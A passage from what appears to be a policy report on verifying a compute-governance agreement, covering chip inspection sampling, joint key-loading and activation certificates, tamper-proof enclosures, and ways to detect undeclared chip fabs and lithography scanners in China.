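A method that left chips intact would let inspectors examine many more of them. Silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths a little above 1,000 nanometres. Huang shines this light through the back of a chip and uses a modified digital camera to photograph the reflection from the lowest metal layers. The chip can stay on its circuit board as long as the package leaves the back of the silicon exposed.

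Huang's pictures resolve details down to about a micrometre (1,000 nanometres). They show a chip's main blocks and the size of its memories to within a few rows or columns, but not individual logic gates. Inspectors could use them to check that every chip has the same general layout as the ones they took apart. They would notice a missing block or a large new one, but not a few altered gates.

Huang proposes narrowing this gap by combining infrared images with a self-test that is hard to fake. The test would mix in data from the chip's normal operation, so that any circuit built to fake the answer would have to be big enough for the camera to see. On a finer process the same circuit is smaller, so the test would have to involve more data. A host state's own designers would build the self-test, and reviewers would have to examine it too.

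Laboratory X-ray machines can image the whole depth of a chip, but most are not much sharper than the infrared camera. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) puts the resolution of commercial machines at 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre. The team's own instrument, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reached 75 to 80 nanometres on a chip from the much older 130-nanometre generation, but they had to thin the chip until only six circuit layers remained. Collecting the data took just over ten hours for a volume of about 1,200 cubic micrometres, smaller than a grain of fine sand, although they calculate that two hours would have been enough.

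The sharpest X-ray images come from synchrotrons, particle accelerators the size of a large building. The Paul Scherrer Institute reports imaging a state-of-the-art chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres, which would be fine enough for SMIC's circuits. However, the sample was a pillar less than 5 micrometres across that the researchers had cut out of the chip.

Synchrotrons can also scan chips without cutting them, if operators tilt the chip so that the beam passes through less silicon. Levi and Aeppli describe a test in which their team planted a small difference in the design file of a 16-nanometre chip. When the researchers compared the file with the scan, they saw the difference at once.

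The method was slow. Scanning a square 0.3 millimetres on a side took 30 hours at 500-nanometre resolution, and a patch 40 micrometres wide took 60 hours at 19-nanometre resolution. At those speeds, a whole 665-square-millimetre die would take 25 years at the coarser resolution, and a one-square-millimetre security module would take more than four years at the finer one. The instrument's largest scanning area is 1.2 by 1.2 centimetres, about a fifth of such a die.

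Levi and Aeppli expected improvements to X-ray sources and optics to increase the beam's strength by up to 10,000 times. They calculated that their system could then scan a square centimetre at 250 nanometres in under 30 hours. In USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024), Levi says that after a few upgrades there will be no real barrier to offering non-destructive reverse engineering as a service. But Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, including Levi, write in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025) that such imaging is still too slow for inspecting chips on a large scale. For now, inspectors could use a synchrotron to settle a dispute about a small part of one chip, but not to screen a fab's output.

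Huang notes that most forms of inspection, including electron microscopy, X-rays and infrared imaging, would not reveal changes in doping, so inspectors would need electrical tests as well as the fab's implant records.

### How many chips to examine

The most detailed examination destroys the chip, so inspectors can never perform it on a chip that will be used. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), a paper on secure processors, recommends combining destructive imaging with cut-and-choose. The maker produces a batch without knowing which chips the inspectors will pick. The inspectors open some at random and accept the rest if those are sound.

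If a fraction f of the chips lack the agreed feature, a random pick has a chance of 1 − f of being a good chip. The chance that n picks are all good is (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of picking at least one bad chip is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

This is Baker's sampling formula in another form. The table uses the 192,000 chips that the fab finished in the earlier hypothetical month.

| Share of chips in violation | Sample for a 95 percent chance | Sample for a 99 percent chance | The 95 percent sample as a share of the month's output |
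|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 59 | 90 | 0.03 percent |
| 1 percent | 299 | 459 | 0.16 percent |
| 0.1 percent | about 3,000 | about 4,600 | 1.6 percent |

The sample needed for a 95 percent chance of including a bad chip is roughly three divided by the share of chips that are bad. It hardly depends on the fab's output, so a fab ten times larger would need the same sample size to reveal a violation affecting 1 percent of its chips. A small batch would need a slightly smaller sample. If 10 chips in a batch of 1,000 were bad, a random sample of 299 would have a 97 percent chance of including one.

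A large fab gives a state more room to hide a fixed number of bad chips. The hypothetical fab makes about 2.3 million chips a year, so 10,000 chips, Baker's minimum for a serious violation, would be only 0.43 percent of its output. Inspectors would need to sample about 690 chips over the year to have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one bad chip.

The formula assumes that the laboratory recognises every bad chip it examines. If it recognised only half of them, inspectors would need about 600 chips instead of 299 to catch a violation affecting 1 percent of chips. Puschner and colleagues found only half of the replaced cells on their 28-nanometre chip. But a laboratory's mistakes may not be random. If its images cannot show a certain change, it will overlook that change in every chip, and even a sample of 10,000 would not reveal it.

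The right sample also depends on how the state is likely to cheat. A flaw in the approved design would be in every chip, so inspectors could look for it by studying a few chips in great detail. If only one chip in a hundred had the flaw, they would need to examine the full 299. At two weeks per chip, photographing just the lowest layer of the security module in 299 chips would take 12 microscopes about a year.

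Few inspectorates would have that capacity, which is a strong reason to check the masks as well.

### Choosing and replacing the sample

The calculation holds only if every finished chip has the same chance of selection. Inspectors should therefore draw the sample themselves from the whole output, after the final test and before shipment. If the host state chose the chips, or knew in advance which serial numbers the inspectors would want, it could hand over compliant ones every time.

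The two sides can select chips at random without trusting each other's random numbers. Each chooses a secret number and gives the other a hash of it. When the batch is complete, both reveal their numbers, and a computer combines them to select the chips. An inspector should then collect those chips in person and seal them. If the plant reports that a selected chip was lost or damaged, inspectors should treat the inspection as failed until the plant explains what happened. Otherwise, a state could hide every incriminating chip by reporting it lost or damaged.

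The sample should also cover every grade of chip and every customer. If a state made all its ungoverned chips for one military buyer and persuaded inspectors to exempt that buyer for reasons of secrecy, they could not find the violation however many chips they tested from civilian orders.

Destroying the sampled chips would cost relatively little. If each chip were worth $10,000, destroying 690 a year would cost about $7 million, or 0.03 percent of the value of the fab's output. The microscopes and experts would probably cost much more.

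Inspectors could reduce even this loss by using dies that fail the probe test, which the fab has to crush anyway. In the earlier example, 1.12 million dies fail each month. A scanner prints good and bad dies from the same masks, and the fab does not learn which ones work until the test, so a failed die usually shows the layout as well as a working one. It also has no package for technicians to remove.

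Inspectors would still have to destroy some working chips, because a fab could print a few dies from the approved masks, falsely declare them failures, and use altered masks for the rest of the wafer. Examining finished chips would also reveal changes made after the probe test, such as a blown fuse or different firmware.

Inspectors could also take more chips than their laboratory can examine and keep the rest under seal. The host state would not know which of these the laboratory would eventually open, or how good its microscopes would be by then.

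## Does the loading of keys give inspectors a hold on each chip?

A laboratory could take apart only a few hundred chips a year, but every chip that needs to prove its identity must receive or register a device key. If inspectors shared control of that step, no chip could enter the register without passing a station they watched. The same procedure would give them a count of the registered chips and a list of their identities. How much this restrains the host state depends on what a chip can do without a key.

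### How a chip gets its identity

*A Comprehensive Framework for Building Highly Secure, Network-Connected Devices* (2025) sets out the usual steps for loading keys. A random-number generator produces a private key, and an algorithm computes the matching public key. A trusted authority then signs the public key to create a certificate, which the factory stores on the chip. According to Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100*, the factory burns the H100's private key into fuses and NVIDIA issues the certificate.

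Large makers divide the signing among several levels. For its network switch trays, NVIDIA has a root authority, a second authority at its headquarters, and a separate one for each factory to certify the devices made there. If a thief stole one factory's signing key, NVIDIA could cancel that factory's authority and keep the rest.

OpenTitan, an open-source project that designs security modules, has published its factory procedure in *Device Provisioning*. At wafer test, a machine writes a public identifier into each die's fuses and can lock the die for transport. After packaging, a second machine unlocks the chip, tests it again and sets up its keys. This machine works with a server attached to a hardware security module, a hardened device that guards signing keys. The server can generate the chip's secrets and inject them in encrypted form, or the chip can generate its own, in which case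 the server only signs the certificate. In both cases the server sends the certificate to a register.

Inspectors should prefer chips that generate their own keys, because a server that injects keys has held a copy of each one. Commercial makers also worry about dishonest factories. *Automotive HSMs* (2026), a paper on security modules for cars, calls for traceability during key loading to prevent overproduction and cloned keys.

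### Keys from manufacturing variation

With a physical unclonable function (PUF), the chip doesn't need to store its key. When a memory cell powers up, it settles at 0 or 1 depending on tiny differences between its transistors. Thousands of cells produce a pattern that is nearly the same every time the chip starts, and the chip derives its key from that pattern. Heat, voltage and ageing flip some of the bits, so the chip keeps correction data to recover the same key. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (Karimian, 2026) lists exposure of this correction data among the weak points of PUFs.

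*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* prefers PUFs to fuses because attackers can read fuses with a microscope, and because a manufacturer cannot predict or control the physical variations that PUFs rely on. It recommends "weak" PUFs, which produce only a few keys and are already in wide commercial use. "Strong" PUFs can respond to a huge number of challenges, but attackers have used machine learning to predict their responses.

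A host state could have its chip designer fake the PUF with a circuit that computes a random-looking pattern from the chip's serial number and a secret formula. The state could then work out every key, and inspectors who saw only the outputs would not notice. Even a genuine PUF gives limited protection. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) points out that the key still passes through wires and registers when the chip uses it, and an attacker with the right probes might read it there.

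### A station under joint control

*Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025), a commercial proposal, comes close to what inspectors would need. A new chip sits physically inside a hardware security module while the module registers the chip's PUF responses. The register rejects any later attempt to register the same chip.

Inspectors and the host state could run a similar station at the final test, each with its own sealed security module. The procedure below uses standard cryptography, but no one has tried it under a treaty:

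1. A machine places a finished chip in the station's socket while the inspectors' camera reads the serial number on the package.
2. The chip generates a secret number a and sends the station A = aG, where G is a fixed public point on an elliptic curve. Computing A from a is easy, but working back from A to a is practically impossible.
3. The inspectors' module replies with a random number r. The chip adds the two numbers, and a + r becomes its private key.
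4. The station computes the matching public key, A + rG, and asks the chip to sign a new message.
5. If the signature is valid, both modules sign one certificate for that chip. The register rejects any certificate that lacks either signature.
6. After each shift, both sides compare the number of certificates with the final-test log and with a physical count of packages.

Since r is different every time, no two chips leave with the same key, even if the designer rigged their generators to produce the same a. The inspectors never learn a. The host state learns r only if it taps the connection or the chip later leaks it, so the inspectors should supply the socket and cable. *Integrating Hardware Security into a Blockchain-Based Transactive Energy Platform* (2020) also describes a protocol that takes random inputs from both the station and the chip.

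The two sides would also have to trust the signing modules. *A Touch of Evil* (2017) describes cryptographic hardware built from untrusted components that generate their secrets after leaving the setup facility. That facility must prevent tampering but has no secrets to protect, so both sides could watch everything it does.

In the earlier hypothetical month, 192,000 packages passed the final test. If registration took 30 seconds each, three stations running day and night could handle them. There should also be 192,000 certificates. If there were 400 extra, the state would hold 400 certified keys that matched no counted chips, while a shortfall of 400 would mean that 400 working chips were missing from the register.

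A state could also try to register something that is not a chip. A computer wired to the socket could carry out every step, and the state would then have a certified key in ordinary software that it could use to sign false attestations. OpenTitan's procedure guards against fake devices with a secret authentication function, but this works only if the fab and the packaging company do not collude to defeat it, and a host state could direct both. Inspectors would therefore have to watch real packages go into the socket and X-ray a sample of them.

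### Chips that work without a key

Suppose the host state takes 10,000 finished chips off the line just before the key-loading station and sends them to a secret data centre. The chips have no certificates, but the data centre doesn't require any, and the chips train models just as fast as registered ones. The register accurately lists the other 182,000 chips, so inspectors could discover the loss only from their counts of wafers, dies and packages.

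Some security modules keep a new chip partly locked, which can keep thieves and customers out but wouldn't stop a host state, because it would have every password. Caliptra, an open-source module for data-centre chips, starts in a raw state and moves through testing and manufacturing states to production. Fuses record each move, so the chip can't go back. The chip needs a password-like token to leave the raw state, but CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* explains that this token is a constant in the circuit design. The designer therefore knows it, and the factory's own testers program the later tokens.

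### Making activation bind

Researchers have studied locked chips for years as a defence against over-building, in which a fab makes extra copies of a customer's design. *Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication* (2017) notes that these defences are called hardware metering. Passive metering gives each chip an identity so that the customer can recognise extras. Active metering keeps each chip locked until the customer unlocks it. *ICtoken* (2024) uses both, because a register of chip identities can stop a fab from selling extra chips under the original brand but can't stop those chips from working under another brand.

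Active metering often relies on logic locking, in which the designer adds gates that each take one bit of a secret key as input. In the simplest version, each gate passes a signal unchanged if its key bit is 0 and flips it if the bit is 1, so a wrong key garbles the chip's results. *COMA* (2019) lists Ending Piracy of Integrated Circuits (EPIC) among the schemes that start a chip in a locked state, and says that combining active metering with a PUF gives every chip a different key.

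Logic locking has a poor record against attack. One well-known method needs only the locked design and a single working chip. A program searches for an input that produces different outputs under different possible keys, tries it on the working chip, discards every key that produces a wrong output, and repeats. Because of this attack, Karimian does not consider key length alone a meaningful guarantee. Karn, Mankali and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logic Encryption*, write that most locking schemes have been successfully attacked over time. *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026) reports that existing attacks broke several leading schemes with little computation. Both papers propose new schemes that resisted the attacks tried on them, but *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) had already described a decade in which schemes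 were proposed and then attacked.

Even unbreakable logic locking would not help inspectors. It depends on keeping the key and the unlocked design from the fab, and in a host state the designer could give the fab either one.

Inspectors need a lock that holds even when the state knows how it works, and digital signatures can provide one. The masks would print the public halves of both sides' signing keys into every die. At start-up, the chip would check for an activation certificate that identifies that specific chip and carries both signatures. Without one, the processor cores would stay off. Studying the whole design would not enable the state to forge a certificate.

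If this worked, it would solve much of the counting problem. The 80,000 working dies a month that a false yield could hide, and the dies on 500 smuggled wafers, would be useless unless the state defeated the check itself.

Altering a single mask to add a wire might be enough to bypass the check. Test modes are another weak point, because the fab has to test each die before anyone activates it. If the test mode could run ordinary programs, the operator of a secret data centre could leave its chips in that mode permanently. The design would have to limit testing to short, fixed patterns that are useless for training.

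The state could also attack chips it already has. Petrie and Aarne describe voltage glitching, in which an attacker briefly disturbs the power supply just as the chip checks a signature, so that the chip accepts a false one. The state could fit a small glitching circuit to every board in a secret data centre. Designers commonly defend against this by making the chip repeat the check.

Inspectors would therefore have to review the design for ways around the activation check and confirm that the fab printed the approved version. The key station can't replace either job, but it lets reviewers concentrate on whether anything can start the cores without a valid certificate.

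### Copied keys and firmware updates

A state could register a chip properly and copy its key afterwards, either by reading the fuses under a microscope or through a hidden route in the design. With the key, it could fake the chip's attestations and, as Scher and Thiergart warn, its location. A genuine PUF limits the damage because the state can't give a second chip the same physical pattern. If the activation check depends on that pattern, a copied key won't unlock another chip.

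Control of firmware could matter even more. A chip's designer can normally sign updates, so a host state's designer could sign one that removed a governance feature from every chip without changing a mask. Baker and colleagues list this among the problems of an untrusted designer and conclude that verifiers seem to need a way to revoke keys.

It would be safer to require both sides' signatures on every update from the start. Inspectors at the key station would then have to check which firmware keys each chip accepts. Caliptra's reference fuse map, for example, has room for 16 fingerprints of the vendor's public keys and one of the owner's key, along with a setting that disables the protection against old firmware. Before signing a certificate, inspectors should read all of these fields and lock any empty ones, because the state could otherwise add its own key later.

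Revocation works well for chips that someone checks. In OpenTitan's system, the register distributes a list of cancelled certificates, and anyone who consults it can reject a stolen key. A chip with a cancelled certificate would keep working in a secret data centre, since nobody there would consult the list.

Operating licences would also cover those chips, because the licences expire. But the inspecting side could then shut down the host state's legal chips by refusing to renew their licences. A state that builds its own chips partly to escape foreign control is likely to reject that. A permanent activation certificate would be easier to accept, but it could not stop a registered chip from running if the chip later disappeared.

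### Wafer test or final test

If the two sides issued certificates at wafer test, each die would have an identity before it left the fab. Inspectors at the packaging plant could then identify any dies that went missing on the way. In the hypothetical month, the two sides would certify the 480,000 dies that passed the test, but 96,000 of those dies went into the 48,000 two-die packages that later failed. Inspectors would have to cancel those 96,000 certificates when the plant crushed the packages.

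Certifying chips at the final test would avoid this. It would require only 192,000 certificates, one for each working package, but the dies would travel between plants without a registered identity.

OpenTitan's procedure suggests a compromise in which each die receives a public identifier at wafer test and its keys after packaging. In Open Se Cura, an open-source chip project that uses the same approach, the identifier is a 256-bit number, half of which records where the hardware came from. Inspectors could list the identifiers at the fab and accept each one only once at the packaging plant. The state could copy an identifier onto an undeclared die, but only one of the two dies could register, so the state would gain no extra certificate. For a chip with two logic dies, the certificate would name both.

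### Adding the security after fabrication

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would rely much less on the host state's chip design. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing one or more AI chips in a tamper-proof enclosure with a separate guarantee processor. This processor sits between the chips and the outside world, monitors the data that passes, and signs statements about what the chips have done. If sensors detect a break-in, the enclosure erases its keys and can also permanently disable the chips.

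Petrie and Aarne suggest that engineers could add this to existing hardware by replacing the network card that connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Inspectors could then treat the AI chip as a black box. They would work mainly at the plant that assembles servers instead of the fab, watching workers install the guarantee processors, seal the enclosures and register the keys. With eight chips in each enclosure, 192,000 chips a month would fill 24,000 enclosures, or about 800 a day.

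Someone still has to make a guarantee processor that both sides trust. It would be smaller and simpler than an AI chip, so laboratories could examine it more thoroughly. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest using two processors, one from each rival bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Each bloc could also build its own enclosure, with one inside the other.

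They would station staff from each bloc at the production sites and examine one finished device in every 1,000, chosen at random. If 1,000 devices were compromised, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one. If 10,000 were compromised, it would almost certainly include one. For the keys, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production publish its own table, so that outsiders can look for differences.

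A chip that never reaches the assembly plant would still work normally, and the key station has the same weakness. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that security added after fabrication needs extra protection for the supply chain. They consider encrypting the chip's firmware so that it runs only inside an intact enclosure, but a single leaked copy of the unencrypted firmware could unlock every chip. A host state's designer would have that firmware from the start.

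A leading AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which air or liquid must carry out of the enclosure without giving an attacker a way in. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. But a state that wanted to appear compliant would have to open thousands of enclosures without leaving marks that inspectors could later find.

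### Time and trust

A joint key station could start soonest, because factories already use most of the equipment and some existing chips already have suitable keys. Negotiations could still take longer than the engineering, as they did with the X-ray machine at Votkinsk. Until activation is binding, inspectors would have to trust that each chip protects its key and rely on other counts to find any chips that skipped the station.

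Built-in activation would take much longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new security hardware to all leading designs would take one to four years. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, bringing the total to 3.7 to 7.9 years. They based their estimate for older chips on NVIDIA's products, and China might replace its older chips more slowly if SMIC's capacity stays tight. Inspectors would also have to rely on their own review of the design and masks.

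FlexHEGs added after fabrication fall between the two. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Inspectors would need to trust the AI chip much less, but the host state would have to accept partly foreign hardware inside its data centres. Using processors from both blocs makes a hidden backdoor less useful, but Petrie and Aarne note that it may also let a single compromised processor sabotage the chips.

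The two sides could combine these measures, starting with a key station for current chips, adding enclosures at declared data centres when the hardware is ready, and requiring an activation check in the next chip design. Chips made before that design would work without a certificate for as long as they lasted, so inspectors would need to count them as they left the factory.

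## How could production outside the declared fabs be found?

The key station and the counts of wafers, masks and packages cover only the plants the host state has declared. A state that expected thorough inspections at SMIC would have good reason to make its ungoverned chips elsewhere. It could run a fab it had never declared, put undeclared machines inside a declared fab, or use dies it had bought abroad or stored before the agreement began.

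States that cheated on nuclear agreements also built secret facilities. Baker finds no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the IAEA's standard safeguards, but those safeguards missed the secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

### Keeping account of the scanners

Inspectors who could track only one kind of machine should track lithography scanners, because a fab needs them for every layer, few companies can build them, and each weighs many tonnes. SMIC prints its finest layers with immersion scanners, and ASML has 98.7 percent of that market, according to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). Japan's Nikon is the only other long-established supplier.

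The search should start with the sales records of the companies that make lithography scanners. In *Lithography*, the pseudonymous industry veteran Lithos Graphien writes that ASML accounts for every machine and that no Chinese company could run one in secret. ASML's records should give each machine's serial number, buyer and delivery address. The host state would declare every scanner it had, and inspectors would visit each one and check it against the records. They should read the serial numbers on the large parts, especially the projection lens, because a nameplate is easy to swap. The records would also have to go back decades, since ASML reports that almost every system it ever shipped is still in use at a customer's fab.

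Service records could indicate how heavily each scanner is used. ASML's *Customer support* describes how the company monitors performance with software and keeps spare parts close to customers' machines. Some parts, such as those in the laser, wear out with use. If a fab ordered enough of them for twice its declared exposures, inspectors could ask to see the worn ones. The scanner's software also logs its operation, but the host state's engineers might be able to edit the log, so inspectors would need to compare it with the wear on the parts and with footage from their own cameras.

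A hidden scanner could stay out of the service records for some time. Lithos Graphien writes that immersion scanners often run for months without maintenance and much longer without spare parts. Owners can also get parts from third parties. Tom's Hardware's *China's reverse-engineered Frankenstein EUV chipmaking tool hasn't produced a single chip* reports that SMIC and other Chinese chipmakers have upgraded ASML scanners with such parts.

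Export controls could make undeclared production harder to find. Some American officials wanted ASML to stop servicing its scanners in China, because the machines would eventually stop working without parts and maintenance (BusinessLIVE, 2024). But if ASML's engineers stopped visiting a fab, ASML's records of what the machines there were doing would also end. The company still does a lot of business in China, which provided about 16 percent of its net sales in the first half of 2026 (The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, 2026).

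### How few scanners a hidden line needs

The number of scanners a production line needs is:

scanners = wafers × exposures per wafer ÷ (hourly throughput × working hours)

Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm lithography choices* reports ASML's figure of 34 lithography steps for a 7-nanometre wafer printed with immersion scanners, compared with nine for extreme ultraviolet. The figure predates volume production of 7-nanometre chips, and SMIC may need more steps. A SemiWiki forum poster inferred from images of opened chips that SMIC's lowest metal layer alone takes four exposures.

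ASML (2015) rates its NXT:1980Di immersion scanner at 275 wafers an hour. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* puts the machine's uptime above 97 percent, or about 708 hours in an average month. At that speed and uptime, the line would need 5,000 × 34 ÷ (275 × 708) = 0.87 scanners, so one could be enough.

Real fabs are slower than this, because scanners stop for mask changes, wait for wafers and repeat bad exposures. The table adds some less favourable cases. The 40 exposures in its third row are half of the 80-mask set assumed earlier for SMIC, and the half-speed figures allow for delays.

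| Case | Immersion exposures per wafer | Wafers per hour | Result of the formula | Scanners needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML's figures | 34 | 275 | 0.9 | 1 |
| An older scanner, the NXT:1950i | 34 | 175 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Half the 80 masks, half the rated speed | 40 | 138 | 2.1 | 3 |
| All 80 masks, half the rated speed | 80 | 138 | 4.1 | 5 |

In the first three cases, simpler scanners would print the other layers. At 200 wafers an hour, two of these scanners could print 40 layers, but it would take three if they also ran at half speed.

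With the yields used in the earlier example, 5,000 wafers a month would supply 48,000 two-die chips a month, or 576,000 a year. Baker's minimum for a serious violation is only 10,000 chips, which would take about 1,040 wafers. One NXT:1980Di running at its rated speed could make all the immersion exposures for those wafers in 129 hours.

An approximate count of scanners would therefore be of little use, because inspectors would have to account for every immersion scanner in China.

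### What else the line would need

SemiAnalysis estimates that scanners make up about 22 percent of sales of wafer-processing machines, so the industry spends about three and a half times as much on equipment to deposit, etch, implant, polish, clean and measure. A very small line needs more equipment than its output suggests, because it needs at least one machine of each kind.

Those machines need a clean room with filtered air and a floor that hardly vibrates. They also use ultrapure water, hazardous gases and a steady supply of electricity, and they produce acidic waste that the plant has to treat. A satellite could photograph the gas tanks, cooling equipment, water plant and substation. But a fab that makes AI chips looks much like one that makes chips for cars, and China has many fabs.

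Light-sensitive resist may be the most useful material to track. James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, reports that Chinese suppliers hold under 1 percent of the market for the resist that immersion scanners use. Inspectors could therefore check most purchases against the sales records of foreign suppliers, which the host state doesn't control. If each coating took about two millilitres, a line of 5,000 wafers a month would use about 340 litres of resist a month for its immersion layers.

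The 1,040 wafers needed for 10,000 chips would take about 70 litres of resist. A declared fab that processed 45,000 wafers a month would use that much in less than a day, and could easily pass a few bottles to a hidden line. Resist records might therefore reveal a sizeable undeclared fab, but probably not a small one supplied by someone inside SMIC.

Inspectors could look for covert production by tracking skilled workers, who are harder to replace than supplies such as photoresist. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of experts have the skills to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or fabrication, and suggest confirming that they are not working on covert projects. For example, if 50 experienced lithography and etch engineers left SMIC within a few months, inspectors could ask to interview them at their new jobs. Scher and Thiergart also propose tracking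 machines, clean-room components and raw materials, though they doubt that the raw materials are specific enough to AI chips for tracking them to help.

They conclude that building a chip supply chain covertly looks very difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten go further, arguing that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today because they would be too large and complex. They expect this to change as dangerous AI systems need less computing power.

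Both judgements are persuasive if a state has to build a secret fab from nothing, but less so if it already has trained engineers, spare machines and dozens of legitimate plants. Such a state could use a pilot line, where a research institute or toolmaker tests new processes. A pilot line already has about one machine of each type, and 90 wafers a month would be enough for 10,000 chips a year.

### Undeclared machines and borrowed time

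A machine hidden inside a declared fab would share the fab's clean room, gases, water and staff, so an outsider would see no new building and hardly any extra deliveries. But inspectors visit declared fabs. According to Baker, nuclear inspectors check buildings against their declared plans during and after construction, sometimes with equipment that can detect altered rooms or nearby underground spaces.

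Inspectors could first walk through the fab and check its scanners against the list. They could then follow the overhead tracks that carry wafers between machines, because a production scanner needs a regular supply of wafers. If a carrier disappeared from the factory's log for six hours and its wafers came back with another layer printed, the fab's operator would have to explain which machine had printed it.

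Wasil and colleagues want inspectors to compare a fab's real capacity with what it declares, but the scanner formula gives only a rough check. For 45,000 wafers a month, SemiAnalysis's estimate of SMIC's advanced capacity at the end of 2025, the formula gives eight immersion scanners at the rated speed and 16 at half speed. A fab that declared this output and had 12 scanners could need all of them, or it could have several to spare.

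Faster scanners widen the range of output possible from a given number of machines. Raaijmakers reports that the throughput of ASML's immersion scanners rose from 175 wafers an hour to 275 and then 295 over about a decade. Upgrading seven scanners from 175 to 275 wafers an hour could add as much capacity as smuggling in four more of the slower machines. Inspectors should therefore count exposures as well as scanners.

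A state could make the chips on a scanner in a fab that officially makes older kinds of chip, so it might not need to hide a machine. The 129 hours of exposures for 10,000 chips are about 1.5 percent of one scanner's working year. SemiAnalysis says that ASML's NXT:1980 scanners are perfectly capable of printing 7-nanometre-class logic, and that export rules allow them into China and even into certain SMIC facilities. An agreement that put inspectors only at the plants declared as advanced would leave the scanners at other plants unwatched.

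A safer agreement would require the host state to declare every immersion scanner, including those at memory plants, research institutes and toolmakers. Inspectors could fit a sealed counter to each scanner and visit at random to check that the exposures matched the declared product, without needing a permanent post at each site. An older design needs far fewer immersion exposures per wafer than a 7-nanometre one, so a scanner that made too many exposures for the plant's declared wafers would stand out.

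### China's stockpiles, Huawei's fabs and domestic scanners

Chinese companies have bought more equipment than they could install at once. SemiAnalysis explains that the US government usually signals new export controls in advance, and that matching Japanese and Dutch rules often come six months later or never. Chinese buyers rushed to order years' worth of machines during those gaps. SemiAnalysis also wrote in September 2025 that restricted equipment could reach China through a third country, because Japan and the Netherlands had no matching rules on re-export. An inventory would therefore have to include machines still in crates and machines first sold outside China.

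*The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments allow chipmaking equipment only into places likely to comply with a future verification regime. This could limit new sales, but it would not affect the scanners already in China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let states transfer the equipment only if the agreement's technical body authorised and tracked each transfer. Inspectors would still need a complete list of the equipment each state had when the agreement began.

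Huawei makes that list harder to draw up. SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing two years earlier, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. It describes a growing network of shell companies, large new clean rooms, and fabs that it believes Huawei owns and runs. Huawei has also created a toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines, and SiCarrier had recently raised $2.8 billion.

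SemiAnalysis cited reports that these fabs' combined output could exceed SMIC's in 2026. They seem to have been far from that level at the start of the year, when Nikkei put the whole country's advanced output at fewer than 20,000 wafers a month. Analysts already know about many of the buildings, so inspectors' main problem might be ownership. A state could declare SMIC's fabs correctly and leave out a plant that belonged, on paper, to an obscure company, so an agreement should list fabs by address, whoever owns them.

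Scanners made in China are the newest difficulty. In July 2026, The Straits Times reported that China had begun mass-producing immersion scanners, led by Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026) relays a target of about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. Both reports put deliveries later in the year, but two days after TrendForce's, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered the first five. Since press reports conflict even on the first five deliveries, outsiders are unlikely to keep an exact count if output reaches 20 a year.

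Forecasters had not expected such machines so soon. According to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'*, the AI Futures Project had predicted in June that China would reach commercial scale in immersion scanners in the mid-2030s. That forecast could still be right, because five machines are hardly commercial scale and TrendForce notes that they may be slower and less reliable than ASML's. The Chinese machines can print features no smaller than 28 nanometres in one exposure, and James predicts that the first viable domestic scanner that can make 7-nanometre chips will arrive in 2038.

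A secret line could use a scanner too slow and inaccurate for a commercial fab. If a domestic scanner ran at a third of the NXT:1980Di's speed and aligned the layers so badly that only 5 percent of dies worked, it could still print about 1,900 wafers a month. That would be enough for roughly 3,000 chips a month after packaging losses, and the total would pass Baker's figure of 10,000 in four months. It is not known whether Aishengna's scanners can achieve even this at 7 nanometres.

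ASML's books will not list these machines, so inspectors would have to count them as they left the assembly plant. Suppliers' sales provide a second check while some critical parts come from Japan, as TrendForce reports, but that check may not last. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reported in November that another Shanghai maker, SMEE, gets more than 90 percent of the key components for its wafer-printing systems from Chinese suppliers and is moving them into volume production.

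China's extreme ultraviolet machine is a more distant concern. TrendForce describes it as a prototype, and Tom's Hardware reports that it has not made a chip. If it worked, a hidden production line would need far fewer exposures per wafer, and inspectors would have to account for a new kind of machine.

### How nuclear inspectors found secret sites

The IAEA's standard agreements, called comprehensive safeguards agreements, cover nuclear material at sites that a state has declared. Inspectors can ask for a "special inspection" elsewhere, but in practice the agency does so only when it has credible evidence of a violation. It did not carry one out in Syria even after Israel bombed a building that news reports described as a reactor.

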